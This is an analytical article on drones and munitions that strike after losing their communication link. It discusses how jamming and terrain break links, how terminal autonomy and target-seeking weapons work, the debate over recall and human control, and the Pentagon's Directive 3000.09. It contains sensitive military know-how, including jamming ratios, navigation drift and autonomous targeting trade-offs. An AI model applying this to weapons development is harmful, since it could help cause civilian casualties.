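# Weapons that operate without communication links: the loss of recall, abort and predictability

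## How a weapon loses its link, and what is lost with it

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually a quadcopter, that carries a camera and an explosive charge. A pilot several kilometres away watches the live video and flies the drone into the target by radio. Ukraine alone assembled more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Many of the vehicles these drones attack now carry jammers. As a drone approaches one of these vehicles, the pilot's video breaks up and the controls stop working. Over the last few hundred metres, the drone either steers itself or misses.

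The drone has lost its link, the radio, satellite or cable connection through which an operator sees the weapon's camera picture or other sensor data and sends it commands. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Armed forces have responded by building weapons that finish the attack without a link. More of these weapons reach their targets, but the people who launch them can no longer recall them or abort the attack. Recall means ordering a weapon to return or give up its mission after launch. Abort means stopping an attack already under way by steering the weapon away, disarming it or destroying it in flight.

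### One strike, from launch to impact

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* examines a video feed that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone with this kind of guidance. The footage is useful because the pilot's screen shows the state of the link.

Before launch, the crew can cancel the sortie for any reason. During transit, the pilot steers toward the area where the target should be and, while the link works, can turn the drone around at any point, the simplest form of recall. The intercepted screen showed a signal-loss warning several times in this early part of the flight. How a drone responds to signal loss depends on how its builders programmed it. One that needs its link may crash, fly back to its starting point or hover until its battery dies, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *What is Drone Jamming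 and How Can it Be Countered?* describes. A more autonomous drone continues its mission, according to the survey *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), but the operator can no longer intervene.

The pilot then searches for a vehicle, judges whose it is, and sees what is next to it. If the link fails during the search, a drone that relies on its pilot to find the target has nothing to attack, and the mission is probably over.

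In terminal autonomy, an operator picks the target and onboard software steers the weapon over the last stretch without a link. In one drone recording, a menu appeared after 56 seconds and the drone waited for confirmation of a target. Six seconds later the message changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", showing that the drone had locked onto the target. In more capable versions, the software stores an image of the chosen object and follows it from frame to frame, even if it moves. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* describes a cruder version, in which an autopilot holds the last course. This works against a parked tank but not a moving one.

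Once a drone has locked onto its target, the pilot doesn't need to do anything more to complete the strike, but may need to stop it. CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukrainian practice was to let operators override the software. An operator can therefore still steer a locked drone into an empty field while the link holds, but can't abort the strike once the link is lost.

Exposure time is the time between the last moment a person can stop a weapon and its impact or expiry. Under terminal autonomy, it cannot exceed the flight time from lock to impact, because the drone needs a live link to receive its target and the link must therefore survive at least until the lock. The Defense Post's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports on a guidance module that takes over for the final 400 to 500 metres. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, that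 flight would take 16 to 20 seconds.

### Why jamming is strongest near the target

A receiver fails when noise swamps the signal it is supposed to pick up, so the quantity to watch is the ratio of the two at the drone's antenna. In free space the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it has travelled. The course slides in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* set the two received powers against each other. If the operator and the jammer have equal antennas, everything cancels except power and distance:

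jamming ÷ signal = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose an operator transmits with 1 watt, and a vehicle 11 km away carries a 10-watt jammer. When the drone is 6 km from the operator and 5 km from the vehicle, the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the drone is 10 × (6/5)², or about 14. When it is 10 km from the operator and 1 km from the vehicle, the ratio is 10 × (10/1)², or 1,000. The ratio rises about seventyfold over those four kilometres because the operator's signal gets weaker and the jammer's gets stronger as the drone approaches the vehicle.

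Whether a ratio of 14 breaks the link depends on the radio. The missile-control receiver in one of the Academy's exercises works until the jamming is about 17 times as strong as the signal. A drone with that tolerance would still respond to its pilot at 6 km but lose the link about 200 metres later, with 4.8 km left to fly.

With a better radio, the weapon gets closer to the target before it loses the link. In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch channels many times a second in a sequence the enemy does not know, so the jammer has to cover the whole band to be sure of hitting the right channel. Covering ten times the bandwidth leaves roughly a tenth of the jamming power in the channel in use, according to the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack*. In the example, the link would then break 2.2 km from the vehicle, as it would with a transmitter ten times as strong.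 Neither measure prevents the loss, because the ratio of jamming to signal grows without limit as the weapon approaches the jammer.

The square law also overstates how well the operator's signal competes with the jammer's when the drone flies low, because reflections near the ground make signals fade roughly with the fourth power of distance. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) applies this fourth-power rule to ground radios. In one of its examples, a jammer 4 km from a receiver overpowers a slightly weaker transmitter 3 km away, and the transmitter must come within 2.5 km to match it. If the jammer moves to 3 km, the transmitter must come within 1.9 km. Soldiers with radios can walk toward each other to "burn through" the noise, but an attacking drone is flying away from its operator.

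The formula describes only the command link. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, a textbook extract, points out in discussing drones that a jammer can disrupt only a receiver. The video receiver is beside the pilot, so a jammer must reach it there to blank the picture. Jammers are also not always mounted on the target. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) complained that Russian jammers along the front line made it hard to keep a connection from launch onward.

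Links also fail without jamming. Hills, trees and the curve of the earth block the signal as the drone descends below what drone makers call the radio horizon, so the video often cuts out just before impact. In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine is deploying new drones to target Russian armor beyond radio horizon*, one maker says his company gets around this by having the pilot set up the strike from 3 km away and 800 metres up, where the line of sight is still clear, and then do nothing more. At 25 metres per second, the exposure time is two minutes.

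Three kilometres is a long range for locking onto a target. CSIS, relying largely on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, put the average range of target recognition in combat at 1 km. A developer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War in May 2025 said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets even at 500 metres, and that crews struggled to bring such quadcopters within range at all. In the example, the link breaks at 2.2 km with frequency hopping and 4.8 km without. Under jamming of that strength, the drone loses its link before it can lock, so terminal autonomy does not help. Builders can increase the lock range or let the weapon find the target without its pilot. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company that CSIS profiled, was working toward the second option, with drones that would fly without communication to a set zone and attack what they found there.

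### Losing satellite navigation is a separate loss

Jamming can disrupt a weapon's command link or its satellite navigation, and news reports often confuse the two. The command link carries pictures and orders between the weapon and its operator. Satellite navigation, such as the American GPS, is a one-way signal that the weapon uses to work out its position. An FPV drone pilot who loses GPS can still fly by the video. A GPS-guided artillery shell has no command link, but without GPS it may land far from its target. Ukrainian assessments from 2024, cited in the Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS*, recorded this loss of accuracy in Excalibur shells and in the JDAM-ER, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into GPS-guided glide weapons.

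A weapon that has lost both its communication link and satellite navigation falls back on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The weapon estimates its position by adding up these measurements, so small errors accumulate. A constant error in measured acceleration produces a position error of half that error times the square of the time elapsed. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the weapon 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 km off after ten. Cameras that match the ground to stored images can correct the drift, except under cloud or when the season has changed the landscape. The Belfer Center concludes that dependence on navigation grows with autonomy, because a wrong position does more harm when a weapon relies less on its operator.

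The other way to attack a radio signal is spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one, such as one that gives a false satellite position. A jammed receiver can detect that it has no position, and its software can respond, but a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a wrong position.

### Sorting weapons by the last human choice

To understand what is lost when a weapon loses its link, it is more useful to ask what a person last decided, and how long ago, than whether the weapon is autonomous. Public argument tends to divide weapons by autonomy.

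| Class | Last human choice | Example | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered to impact | The point of impact, adjustable to the end | Ordinary FPV drone | None while the link holds |
| Terminal autonomy | One particular object | FPV drone with a guidance module | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Fixed coordinates | A place | Excalibur shell | The flight, or what remains of it |
| Autonomous target selection | A class of targets, and where to look | Harpy | Up to hours |
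| Mines | Where to lay them | Land or sea mine | Until they explode, expire or someone clears them |

In autonomous target selection, the weapon picks which object to strike from a class of targets set before launch. This capability predates the current excitement about AI. The Israeli Harpy has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The same article cites the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025, which can reportedly find, choose and attack targets while its radio control is jammed.

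The best-known official definitions draw their line at this class. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited by its number, Directive 3000.09, sets rules for weapons that select and engage targets once activated, with no further intervention by an operator. It treats as semi-autonomous those that engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Mines fall outside it, and so do munitions that an operator guides by hand. (A White House memorandum in 2026 ordered a review of the directive within 90 days.)

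The distinction is unclear for "specific target groups." In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches drones at a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is hard to say whether a person chose those tanks or only a kind of target. The problem comes from the delay, and a working link would let someone look again.

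A weapon's class does not follow from its airframe either. Russia normally sends the Shahed, a long-range attack drone, to fixed coordinates, but UNITED24 Media's *Guided Shahed Makes Its First Kill Attempt* describes an operator steering one by live link onto a Ukrainian air-defence crew's vehicle, which put that drone in the first class. Jamming alone can move a weapon the other way by cutting its link. The Pentagon has a category for supervised autonomous weapons, in which an operator watches and can step in, but the supervision stops when the link is cut, even if the weapon keeps its label. The Pentagon's directive requires that a weapon unable to keep to its operator's intended time and area either end the engagement or ask for further input. Without a link, it can only end the engagement, and only if its software detects that something has gone wrong.

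### What the loss costs

Without a link, nobody can recall or abort the weapon if a bus pulls up beside the target or a ceasefire takes effect. An enemy can deceive it with false signals or decoys (dummies or disguises meant to make a weapon attack the wrong thing), and no pilot is watching who might notice. It may attack its own or allied forces, known as friendly fire, because it gets no news of where they have moved since launch. It may also behave unpredictably in conditions that its makers did not test. For example, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Russian Lancet drone in early 2024 locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris.

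The Pentagon acknowledges most of this. Its directive's list of possible causes of failure, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023), includes degraded communications, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A drone that flies its last twenty seconds alone toward a tank its pilot has chosen involves all four losses to some degree, and so does a munition that searches a district for hours for anything that resembles a launcher. The dispute is over how large these losses are and for which weapons.

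## The view that acting without a link is worth the costs

The people who build and fly these weapons mostly accept that losing the link has drawbacks, but they think armed forces should tolerate them because the alternatives are worse on a jammed battlefield. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian firms The Fourth Law and Odd Systems, makes this case in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Dozens of Ukrainian units fly his Lupynis drone, which has terminal autonomy. He describes such drones as "just sort of calculators", no more likely to rebel than a warehouse of artillery shells.

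That answers the fear that machines will turn on their makers. The worry here is that a drone that has lost its link can kill the wrong person while operating exactly as programmed. The more serious arguments for these weapons concern jamming, the survival of pilots, the comparison with ordinary munitions, and what the enemy will do.

Many of those who make this case sell the systems, including Azhnyuk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who founded Perennial Autonomy (previously Swift Beat). The Insider's *General AI* (2026) counts Schmidt's company among the key players in the spread of AI along the Ukrainian front. Others have no evident product to sell, such as Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment. A seller's argument may still be right, but the commercial interest is a reason for caution with numerical claims that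 nobody outside the company can check, such as Azhnyuk's remark that better technology can make a force "10,000 times more effective".

### A jammed drone that needs its pilot achieves nothing

The premise of this argument is that jamming breaks many links before impact, causing drones that need a link to miss. The ability to abort an attack is useful only if the weapon would otherwise have hit. An armed force that insists on a link therefore gives up the strike without gaining a useful ability to abort it.

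In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Zhluktenko says that much of Ukraine's current drone fleet has terminal autonomy. Perennial Autonomy's Hornet, for example, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Its signal can drop in a sharp turn or a steep dive, so it needs terminal autonomy even where nobody is jamming. The report also describes Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, when Ukraine hid drones in trucks and drove them close to Russian air bases. After losing their signal, the drones kept to their programmed routes and struck their assigned targets. A rule that every drone must keep its link would have wasted a covert operation that Ukraine could hardly repeat. But an operator is unlikely to need to abort a strike on a military air base.

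The argument is weakest in claiming that a force gets nothing in return for the strikes it loses when links fail. If the link fails just after a bus has pulled up beside the target, a drone that needs its pilot will probably miss, but one already locked onto the target will not. Most lost strikes are a waste, but a few spare bystanders, and the argument depends on how few. Jamming also doesn't affect fibre-optic drones, which pilots fly through a thin glass cable, so the premise that jamming cuts the link holds only where a cable is impractical.

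Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, gives a reason to think the lost human control was worth less than it seems. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* he calls keeping a "human in the loop" a "nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. This criticism is fair when an officer approves targets that software proposes, but it applies less to an FPV pilot who found a vehicle on the video and is still watching it.

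### The enemy hunts pilots who transmit

A pilot who steers by radio has to transmit, and an enemy with direction-finding antennas can trace the signal to its source. Drone crews are valuable, so the enemy attacks those it finds. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine. A weapon that needs less transmission will therefore keep more pilots alive.

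Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, so the argument is urgent there. The officials and manufacturers CSIS interviewed wanted to take soldiers out of direct combat, which the think tank calls "an existential necessity" for Ukraine's forces. Gatopoulos and Arhirova report in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* that Danylo Tsvok, a senior Ukrainian AI official, credits AI with reducing the risk to soldiers.

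Terminal autonomy makes pilots safer by reducing the time they spend transmitting, mainly because they need to fly less often. The reduction within a single flight is small. At 25 metres per second, a 10 km flight takes 400 seconds, and a pilot who stops transmitting when the drone locks on 500 metres from the target avoids only the last 20 seconds, or 5 percent. But CSIS found that drones with autonomous navigation often need one or two sorties per target where others need eight or nine, and going from eight flights to two cuts transmission time by about three quarters. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, another Ukrainian manufacturer, says in the 24 Канал report that autonomous functions also let one operator control more drones at once, so fewer crews need to be near the front.

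Radio silence doesn't make a crew safe, however. In a New York Times story reposted under the title *Ukranian Drones*, a Ukrainian pilot is sent to kill or drive off a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses near the border, after a surveillance drone spotted signs of the team's arrival. Distance also protects soldiers, and it doesn't require giving up the link. In *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026), an operator uses a tablet to aim a machine gun mounted on a ground robot, sometimes from a dugout hundreds of metres away.

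A crew can avoid transmitting from launch onward only if the weapon finds its own target. Taken to its conclusion, the argument from pilot survival therefore favours autonomous target selection, where the exposure time can run to hours. The Fourth Law says its own drones do not go that far; the head of its test team told NPR that humans select the target.

### Nobody can recall a shell either

Crews cannot recall an artillery shell or an unguided bomb, yet armies use both in great numbers, and few people propose banning them for lack of recall. If that lack is acceptable in a shell, it should be acceptable in a drone that at least has a camera. Kramer reports that some experts go further and argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI. In their view, a weapon that can make even an imperfect decision before it strikes is safer than one that cannot detect what it will hit.

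A commander whose drones cannot get through jamming will probably call for artillery instead. The harm that counts against a drone without a link is therefore the harm it does beyond what the shells would have done. Critics often make the mistake of comparing the drone with an ideal operator who has a clear picture and time to think.

But a gun crew knows roughly where its shell will land. If the shell falls within 100 metres of the aim point, it will strike somewhere in an area of about 0.03 square kilometres, at a time the crew can predict to within seconds. The crew can check that area for civilians before firing. A drone that searches a square five kilometres on each side may strike anywhere in 25 square kilometres, about 800 times as much ground, at any time in what may be an hour. Nobody can check all of that ground, and the parts they do check may change before the drone arrives.

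The searching drone attacks only what its software matches to a target, so the risk falls on particular objects rather than on everything in its square. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, each time independently. If the drone passes 200 civilian vehicles before it meets a real target, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. So even a low error rate per vehicle can create a substantial risk in a busy district. A shell can't misidentify a vehicle, though it will kill anyone who happens to be where it lands.

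A drone locked onto one vehicle compares much better with a shell. Its operator knows the target but not exactly where the drone will hit it. In 20 seconds, a truck moving at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres. The drone follows it, while a shell aimed at the truck's old position hits the road or whoever has since arrived there. The locked drone is clearly the more discriminating weapon against a moving target. The operator is unsure only of what the truck might drive past in those 20 seconds.

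Defenders of searching weapons reply that the camera can also be used to call off an attack. Makers could program a drone to break off when it detects a red cross or a crowd, or when it finds no confident match, which no shell can do. The software would in effect restore some of the power to abort that the link used to provide.

The reply has merit, but the software can hold fire only for things its makers trained it to recognise, and a surrendering crew or a newly announced ceasefire may not look like anything in the training images. The more certain the software has to be before it attacks, the more real targets it will let pass, so an army that built the drone to beat jamming will be tempted to set that threshold low. A camera also doesn't protect anyone from a bad choice of target. According to Ukrainian officials, the Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia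 in July 2026 carried software trained to recognise propane tanks.

This argument also assumes that the drone replaces an artillery shell. That comparison is no longer the right one if a commander sends the drone where no one would have fired artillery, such as into a town, or uses it in place of a drone with a working cable.

### The enemy may accept the costs first

Weapons without links win engagements that weapons with links lose. A side that refuses to field them loses soldiers and ground to a side that does. Russia has already begun, so Ukraine would suffer these losses if it held back. The evidence that Russia has begun has grown. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* lists the Geran-4, a drone unveiled in 2026 that detects and strikes targets on its own. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukraine also says that Russia has been testing autonomous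 drones on Zaporizhzhia since May.

Despite his doubts about human control, Hoskins thinks the outcome is predictable: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." LB.ua's 2026 interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, The Fourth Law's communications director, has an even blunter headline, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development").

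Larger powers have acted to similar effect, possibly for similar reasons. In late September 2026, American and Russian diplomats succeeded in removing a clause on human control over AI in lethal weapons from a UN draft, according to Washington Post reporting cited in РБК-Україна's *Рік до війни без людей?* (2026).

The argument explains why each side adopts such weapons, but it doesn't show that either is better off once both have them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither had armed. *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, an AI Frontiers article whose writer spent time with drone units in Ukraine, describes the result as a "race to the bottom", in which troops put on civilian clothes to evade drones while targeting systems struggle to tell combatants from civilians. A country under invasion cannot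 end such a race alone, but the same reasoning that leads it to keep up also gives it a motive to seek limits that bind both sides.

Acting without a link poses a further difficulty for Ukraine because most of the fighting takes place on its territory, so a Ukrainian drone that picks the wrong target will usually hit Ukrainian civilians or troops. Russia runs much less risk of hitting its own people. The best defence against a Russian weapon also doesn't have to be a copy of it. Ukraine's defence ministry has reported technology that automates up to 95 percent of the work of intercepting enemy drones but still has the operator designate the target.

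### What Zelenskyy and Fedorov said in 2026

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2026 that there was a real likelihood that AI, and not only people, would start making battlefield decisions the following year. He used this forecast to argue for ending the war first and, as РБК-Україна's *Зеленський* (2026) reports, called on world leaders to deliberately slow the development of weapons. A year earlier, in the President of Ukraine's *Speech by the President During the General Debate* (2025), he had told the same assembly that "weapons decide who survives". The two positions are compatible, since Zelenskyy can think that Ukraine must arm itself and still fear where the competition leads.

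Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the New York Times in late July that Ukraine had tested such weapons. Its forces are trying out AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza's summary, and nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a drone without a link sends back no video of what it hit. If an engineer's account of drones in a "Terminator mode" killing Russian soldiers in 2024 is right, these are not Ukraine's first such trials.

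These tests seem to conflict with the defence ministry's rules, which, according to UNITED24 Media, prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target. Fedorov has since launched an "Army of Robots", which is meant to put machines into the deadliest battlefield roles.

### What would have to be true

The view holds for terminal autonomy if few targets become wrong to strike in the seconds between lock and impact. CSIS put success at 10 to 20 percent for drones under constant manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation; the midpoints are 15 and 75 percent. Suppose that one target in 100 becomes wrong to strike after the lock, and that a pilot with a link would catch every such case. Then 100 drones without links make 75 strikes, of which fewer than one is wrongful. Compared with manual control, the force gains about 80 legitimate hits for each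 wrongful one. If one target in five becomes wrong to strike, it gains about three, and whether that is enough depends on what the wrongful strike destroys.

For weapons that search for their targets, acting without a link is worth the costs only if further conditions hold. The area must contain so few civilians and objects that resemble the target that the risk of a mistaken attack stays small over the whole flight. The software must perform about as well there, against an enemy trying to fool it, as it did in testing. The weapon must also replace shells or bombs that the force would otherwise have fired. These conditions could plausibly be met for a ship on an empty stretch of sea or a radar in an evacuated zone, but they are much harder to meet in a city where people still live.

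## The view that such weapons need set limits or a link that cannot be jammed

If losing the link is tolerable over empty sea but not in an inhabited city, an armed force could keep the weapons and write that difference into its rules. People who hold this middle view disagree about what the rules should require. Some accept that the link will fail, provided that someone sets the target, area and duration of the attack before launch. Others want a person to stay connected to the weapon until impact, through a cable or a radio that resists jamming.

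In the first form of this view, commanders exercise most of their control in advance. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, the retired American general David Petraeus argues that they must give the weapon geographic boundaries, time limits, target criteria and abort conditions, and plan for communications to fail. An article from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, takes the second position. It argues that human command must keep the power to monitor, redirect or terminate an action at every level, because software cannot yet interpret intent or weigh the moral consequences of an attack.

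A radio can only partly meet the demand for a link that cannot be jammed, because every radio fails close enough to a jammer. Only a cable fully meets it, and a cable limits the weapon's range.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires when the link fails

Pentagon policy relies on set limits. Directive 3000.09 does not require a weapon to keep its link. It also does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the last revision.

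The current text, which the U.S. Department of Defense issued in January 2023, has no separate rule for lost communications. It treats a jammed link as one cause of failure among others, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. The glossary defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A drone that carries on after losing contact with its pilot can therefore comply.

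The most relevant rule requires such a drone to end an engagement that it cannot complete within the intended time and area. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will keep to these limits, but the directive sets no maximum time or area. A three-hour search of a whole district could satisfy the rule if the commander intended it. Three senior officials would normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and check that its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets.

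The Pentagon's AI principles, which form part of the directive, require "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is harder to reconcile with a lost link, because no person can then stop the weapon. The weapon's own software might be able to, but malfunctioning software cannot be relied on to detect its own fault.

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons did contain a rule for lost communications. It covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which are supposed to attack only targets an operator has selected. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon was not allowed to select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already chosen. For example, a drone whose pilot had picked out a tank could finish its attack on that tank but could not select another.

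The 2023 text drops that sentence. The change matters less than it seems, because the sentence was a condition for skipping senior review, not an outright ban. A drone that picks its own targets in a fallback mode still needs senior approval, since it now counts as autonomous. But the exemption from review depends on how the makers intend the weapon to function, whereas the 2012 sentence set a design requirement for what had to happen when the link failed.

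The 2023 revision also changed other provisions. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes it as the first major update since 2012. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the original policy.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
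| What testing must do | "Ensure" that the weapon keeps to them | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms, if they do not select people as targets | Those attacking materiel only, now including weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires legal review |

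The area limit makes the 2023 text stricter for a weapon that searches, but the wider exemption loosens the text. A gun on a ship is close to the people who supervise it, so an enemy can hardly jam the connection. A weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle is exempt because people supervise it, but that supervision may depend on a radio.

A third version may be coming. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the White House memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 set the 90-day deadline and ordered annual reviews. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public one. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the aim of the update as ensuring that autonomous weapons "respect the chain of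 command and operational authorities", but that doesn't settle what they should do when out of contact.

Some in Congress want to move closer to the second form. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what the draft would require. Weapons would have to allow supervision by operators, provide a method for intervention or termination and a fail-safe that enables manual control, and supply controllers with monitoring data. A drone that has lost its link can do none of this. It is unclear from the summary whether these functions must keep working under jamming or only be included in the design, and the draft's effect on weapons that operate without a link depends largely on the answer. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses"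 of the technology, which suggests that including them in the design would be enough. In July the bill's passage was uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association.

### How a limit does part of the work of recall

Recall lets a person act on news that arrives after launch. A limit set before launch cannot be adjusted in response to that news, but it can reduce how much the news matters.

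A time limit caps exposure time. Suppose that in some district an event that ought to stop an attack happens at random, on average once every two hours. The chance of at least one such event while the weapon is beyond recall is 1 − e^(−t/2), with t in hours. That comes to 0.3 percent over 20 seconds, 8 percent over ten minutes and 39 percent over an hour. An onboard clock also needs no signal from outside, so jamming cannot defeat it. (Rules that require some mines to deactivate themselves rest on the same idea.)

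A timer does not help if something happens before it expires, and it does little to limit where the weapon can go. At 25 metres per second, a drone with ten minutes to fly can reach anything within 15 km. What the drone does when time runs out also matters, because one that lands with a live warhead endangers whoever finds it.

An area limit caps the number of people the weapon can hit. If the area is small, the commander can check it before launch and warn friendly units to stay out. That check is no longer valid if someone enters afterwards, and the limit itself fails if the weapon miscalculates its position. Without satellite navigation, inertial drift can reach 1.8 km after ten minutes. To be sure of staying inside a square 5 km on each side, the weapon could attack only where it computes that it is at least 1.8 km from every edge, which leaves about 2 of the 25 square kilometres. After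 five minutes the error is only 450 metres and about 17 square kilometres remain usable, so a short time limit makes an area limit more dependable. Spoofing is worse than drift because a spoofed weapon has no indication that it needs a margin.

A weapon given a preselected target does not choose what to attack. The U.S. Department of Defense defines preselection fairly strictly, so that a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a selected group but a particular model of tank does not. For "fire and forget" missiles, which home in without further help, the department's directive relies on the crew's tactics. The crew must maximise the probability that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on, so selection in effect depends on careful timing and a small search area.

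Choosing the target in advance does not help if the pilot chooses wrongly, the crew surrenders, or an ambulance pulls up alongside. The tracker can also slip from the chosen object to something else, as seems to have happened with the Lancet that swerved into debris.

An FPV drone that locks onto a vehicle from 500 metres already meets all three limits. It has one target, flies for about 20 seconds after locking on, and can do harm only along a short stretch of road. The first form of the middle view therefore permits terminal autonomy almost automatically and restricts weapons that search for targets.

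### Why a commander might want a tether

The case for a permanent link can be military as well as ethical. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, describes the preference for keeping a human "on the loop", able to watch and step in, as more than a normative one. Commanders answer for what their weapons do, so they will hesitate to launch one they cannot stop, which makes the weapon less useful.

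Commanders' reluctance to use a weapon can cancel out a large technical advantage. According to CSIS's figures from Ukraine, drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about five times as often as manually controlled drones. But they will destroy fewer targets if commanders are willing to use them on fewer than one in five of the occasions when they would use manual ones.

The harm from a single mistake can also outweigh the benefit of the engagement. In a June 2026 letter quoted by DefenseScoop, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that friendly fire or civilian harm could cause American forces to lose access to bases and airspace abroad. He added that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such an incident.

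Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, writes from experience of that responsibility. He was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised fire, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He concludes that people must keep making the lethal decisions in close ground combat, though autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude.

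His story only partly supports requiring a communication link. He chose wrongly even though his communications were working, so a link does not guarantee a good decision. But he did receive a panicked radio call about the mistake, and a drone out of contact cannot receive one.

An article in The Cipher Brief starts from the same responsibility but draws the opposite conclusion, that commanders should accept the risk because they will need autonomous systems to survive and win. The claim that commanders will not use what they cannot stop is also not true in general because, as War on the Rocks points out, even existing conventional weapons lack continuous human oversight. Gun crews can at least predict where a shell will land, so the defensible claim is that commanders will avoid a weapon they can neither stop nor predict. If that is right, commanders might trust a weapon with tight limits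 as much as one controlled by cable.

### What the limits cost

Those who think acting without a link is worth the drawbacks object to both forms of this view. A permanent link is a target for jamming, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this tether the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. A weapon cannot unwind a glass fibre across an ocean, and the War on the Rocks article reports that American forces are preparing for combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

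They object that set limits tight enough to be safe also remove the weapon's benefit. The drone in the earlier example has an 18 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle as it searches an area of 25 square kilometres. If the commander cuts the area to a tenth, the drone passes a tenth as many vehicles and the chance falls to 2 percent. But if the real target could be anywhere in the original area, the chance of finding it also falls to a tenth. Harm and benefit both fall by about nine-tenths, so there are about as many mistaken attacks for each real hit as before.

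A limit is more useful when the commander has intelligence about where the target is. If reconnaissance has put the target inside that smaller area with 80 percent probability, the limit gives up a fifth of the hits and prevents about nine-tenths of the mistaken attacks. Without such intelligence, it reduces both in about the same proportion.

Set limits are enough only if commanders know roughly where their targets are and that knowledge stays accurate until the weapon expires. The weapon must also keep to its limits while an enemy jams its navigation, and stop if it can no longer do so. Only demanding tests could show that it does both, and the Pentagon office that would run them under the Senate draft faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Commanders must also choose tight limits even under pressure, which neither version of the directive requires.

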